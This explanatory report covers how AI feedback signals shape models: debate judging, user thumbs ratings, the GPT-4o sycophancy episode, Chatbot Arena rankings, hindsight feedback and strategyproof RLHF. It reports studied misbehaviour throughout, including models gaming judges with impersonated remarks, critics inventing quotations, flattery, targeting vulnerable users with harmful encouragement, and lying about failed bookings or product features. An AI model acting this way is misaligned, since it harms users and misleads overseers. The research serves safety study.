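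Without an almanac, the judge has only two models confidently stating different dates. The outcome may depend on which one sounds more like a teacher, as it did when the judge compared the two explanations. An opponent can also fail to find the flaw, or need more space to explain it than the other side needed to make the claim. A debate should therefore favour the truth when the opponent can find the decisive error and the judge can check it, but it can reward rhetoric if either condition fails.

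Elasky and colleagues found support for both conditions in tests with AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five model pairings, verdicts were significantly more accurate with the critic than when the proposer argued alone. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

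In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the models on the verdicts.

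### Does better judging produce better models?

Better judgments of a model's current answers don't guarantee a better model after training, because the model can change its answers in response to those judgments. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 90 contain a false date and ten mislead by leaving something out. Judges with search results catch 81 of the false dates but none of the omissions, so they approve 19 of the 100. If training removes only the false dates, the model makes far fewer errors, but judges approve all of those that remain. If misleading by omission also gets more approval than admitting ignorance, further training will make it more common.

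*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of debate during training, using an AI judge and mathematics problems. RLAIF is like RLHF, but the feedback comes from AI. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward, r, was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution before the vote and received a reward of 1 − r. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the criticism, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

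Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was only slightly higher than the 72.6% peak without one. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

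Debates had to be short to work. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because it was rewarded only for rejections. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first model reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

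The study also tested a comparison format, in which the judge saw two solutions side by side. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that distractors flipped more comparisons than ratings, and shows the effect during training. But this was a side experiment with one AI judge on problems that have a single correct answer.

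Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues with results less favourable to debate. Accuracy improved, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. The two results aren't directly comparable because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training, and limited how much the model could reason.

Neither experiment used human judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It is therefore unknown whether debate would keep a model accurate when the judges are people, especially on questions where they can't check the decisive claim.

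## What happens when users' clicks and votes are the signal?

Careful judging takes time, and developers usually have to pay for it. They can get free feedback from their chatbots' users by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer or asking which of two answers is better.

Clicks and votes are voluntary, so they come only from users who choose to give them. They take a second, and users give them before acting on the answer. Users also judge answers to their own questions. Someone who asks why the Earth has seasons probably doesn't know, and so can't easily tell when a polished explanation is wrong. A developer can choose paid judges who know the subject and give them time to check. But users know better than any paid judge what they wanted from the answer.

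*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained on user feedback can learn different tricks for different people, because users' messages reveal a lot about them. A model usually has no information about the paid judge who will assess its answer, so training on judges' ratings can teach it only tricks that work on judges in general.

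### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

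OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, dated 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

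Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the version based on the users' response and later called this decision "the wrong call".

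The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, one of the things the test measured. OpenAI's A/B tests also track thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and usage. Bansal and colleagues' reward models had a similar advantage when people judged answers in the format used for training.

OpenAI established what it changed, what its tests found and when it withdrew the update, but it was less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither explanation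 includes an experiment that removed one change at a time.

The suspected mechanism is that changes too small to reverse a preference individually can reverse it together. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 0.10 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.04. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.06, and any two leave it ahead by 0.02, so a developer who tested each change separately would see no reversal. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and heavy training can turn that small lead into a large change in behaviour.

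OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models first, and change how it uses feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

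### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams and colleagues had already tested this kind of training in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO, the method that learns from thumbs up and thumbs down. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback.

When the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. In another task, the model learned to tell users that their trip had been booked when the booking tool had returned an error they couldn't see.

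Not every user would reward an answer encouraging them to take drugs, so in a further test Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations reward such answers. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint and left other differences in place.

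A hypothetical example shows how a small group of vulnerable users can be enough to teach a model harmful behavior. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 40% of them approve of good advice while 90% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the other users, 80% approve of good advice and 5% approve of harmful encouragement. If the model gives everyone good advice, its overall approval rate is 79.2%. If it gives everyone harmful encouragement, the rate is 6.7%. If it gives harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users and good advice to the rest, the rate is 80.2%. Training therefore rewards targeting the vulnerable users most, and a developer watching the average would see only a one-point improvement over giving everyone good advice.

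To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, but the behaviour fell little. The models did better on standard safety tests, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

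Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on users' feedback, and no change when 2% of users were vulnerable. Those tests don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harm, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such users are. But it does show that a model can learn to identify them during training even when they are uncommon.

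### How public votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public website that collects users' judgments, supplied the comparisons for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two models' answers side by side and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to apply the same grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

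The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. On its scale, a 100-point lead means a model should win about 64% of decisive votes against its rival. Because the scores account for opponents' strength, two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never paired in a vote.

Voters appear to have become harder to satisfy without changing which models they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in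 2024.

The change doesn't seem to come from new, more sceptical voters, because the same voters became harsher over time. The data identify voters by network address, so a few of them may each be several people. Harder prompts could also make verdicts harsher, but the increase in harshness remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. They had no access to the text itself.

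A thumbs up is also an absolute judgment, so its meaning could drift in the same way. A developer who pools several years of thumbs ratings might then teach a reward model that older answers were better than they were. Chen and colleagues propose having people judge some unchanged models in every period and subtracting the shared drift. Estimating the drift from other pairs reduced the average trend in a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

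### Style adjustment and Llama 4

Even stable comparisons may reward style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the scores for length and formatting, using the method described earlier for length, and the ranking changed. LMSYS looked into this partly because GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, but warns that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

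In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who had found it weaker than models ranked below it. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and changed their rules.

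### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the ranking favoured a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score is applying best-of-n selection to whole models.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

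In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators rejected the paper's conclusions. They said they would state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and they said the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of the simulation, reports negligible differences between 50 identical entries and estimates the effect at a tenth of the size claimed.

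Part of the disagreement depends on whether the versions differ. Suppose a company tests 27 identical copies, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, and enough fresh votes on the chosen copy will remove that error. But if voters really prefer some versions to others, the winner will keep much of its lead.

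Even if that lead is real, it may not be unfair. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if votes are the goal, but less so if they are supposed to measure accuracy or general ability. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning material from zero to 70% raised its win rate on Arena Hard, which resembles the site's own prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks.

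The site, now called Arena, has since changed its procedure. Under its policy, updated on 30 April 2026, a score from votes on an unreleased model counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This deals with lucky scores, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

### Judging after the consequences

Someone shopping for a television may give a chatbot the highest rating for recommending a cheap one, then find that the television lacks a feature they needed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges give better feedback after seeing such consequences. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after the advice.

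In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer couldn't. The customer asked questions and then bought one product or none. An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared the service at two shops. In the immediate condition, it based its judgment only on the conversations. In the hindsight condition, it was first told whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

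The researchers scored each outcome by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 scores 0.77.

Training on immediate feedback taught the chatbots to make false claims about the products. With one model, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their true utility fell to −0.71. Training the same model on hindsight feedback produced lower satisfaction, 0.41, but raised utility to 0.18. This is consistent with Williams and colleagues' finding that models can learn to lie for immediate approval, though here the customers only wanted a product that worked.

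Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways, choosing questions from a menu and reading prepared replies.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
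| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

From the first row alone, a developer would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Both learned from comparisons, so the large differences in the rows below come from what the judge knew, not from whether it gave choices or ratings.

A simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by distorting it if the simulator never sees the chatbot's claims. Even when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes less accurately, true utility stayed positive, at 0.12. The AI judge also seems to have been a fair substitute for people in this task. In all 10 scenarios that people also judged, most of the 30 participants preferred the same shop as it did.

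The judge was shown only the product the customer had bought, and one chatbot exploited this. When a customer asked for a dishwasher with adjustable racks, the chatbot recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer got what they needed but couldn't tell they had overpaid. Showing the judge all the products would fix this, but real advice rarely comes with a complete list of alternatives.

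Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because a table of features is enough to judge whether the purchase was good. The consequences of medical or career advice are harder to predict, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, long-term outcomes need more than a simple simulation. Some errors have no consequences that a judge would notice, and someone who believes the polished explanation of the seasons may never have reason to regret it.

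### Judges who exaggerate

This report has so far assumed that judges are honest, if sometimes mistaken. But anyone who knows that their feedback will shape a popular chatbot has a reason to misstate their views, and a wide rating scale makes this easy.

Suppose four judges rate answer A 5 and answer B 6, while a fifth rates A 6 and B 5. B wins on average, 5.8 to 5.2. If the fifth judge instead gives A a 7 and B a 1, A wins 5.4 to 5.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person could outweigh 99 others who each prefer B by a point. The dollar amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's study have no upper limit, although dividing each judge's amounts by their standard deviation limits the effect of exaggeration. If judges only pick the better answer, the fifth judge has one vote in five, however strongly they feel.

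Using the median rating instead of the mean also stops this exaggeration, because the medians are 5 for A and 6 for B whether or not the fifth judge exaggerates. But it also discards honest strong opinions. In the first version of the seasons example, the fact-checkers' low ratings of the wrong answer gave the correct one a higher mean, but the wrong one would have the higher median.

People can also gain by lying in comparisons when there are more than two answers. In the earlier example with a third, vague explanation of the seasons, the correct answer had the highest average win rate at 70%, compared with 60% for the polished one. If the majority, who like the polished answer best, falsely claim to prefer the vague answer to the correct one, the correct answer's win rate drops to 40% and the polished one wins.

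*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies judges who systematically misreport their preferences across many comparisons. In an example adapted from the paper, one judge cares only about humour and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both judges report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first judge pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like humour, their reported value for A falls to 0. A's total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the first judge gets the funnier answer.

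A method is strategyproof if no judge can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k judges achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or 10% with ten judges.

The proof treats feedback as an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three outcomes can win, the only deterministic rule that never rewards lying lets one fixed voter decide. That voter may slightly prefer an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone else over the one all the others like best. The chosen answer then has a total value of about 1, compared with nearly k for the rejected one. A related theorem extends the result to rules that use chance.

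Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a model can vary each quality of its answers independently, for instance becoming funnier without becoming less accurate. They also assume that each judge's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method learns a separate reward for every judge and takes the median weight for each feature. A judge whose weight for humour is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The method also allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible case.

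Under these assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each judge makes more comparisons. The loss in average satisfaction also shrinks as the number of judges grows, as long as each supplies enough data. That condition is hard to meet with public feedback. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the average Chatbot Arena user had cast fewer than three votes, far too few to learn a separate reward for each person.
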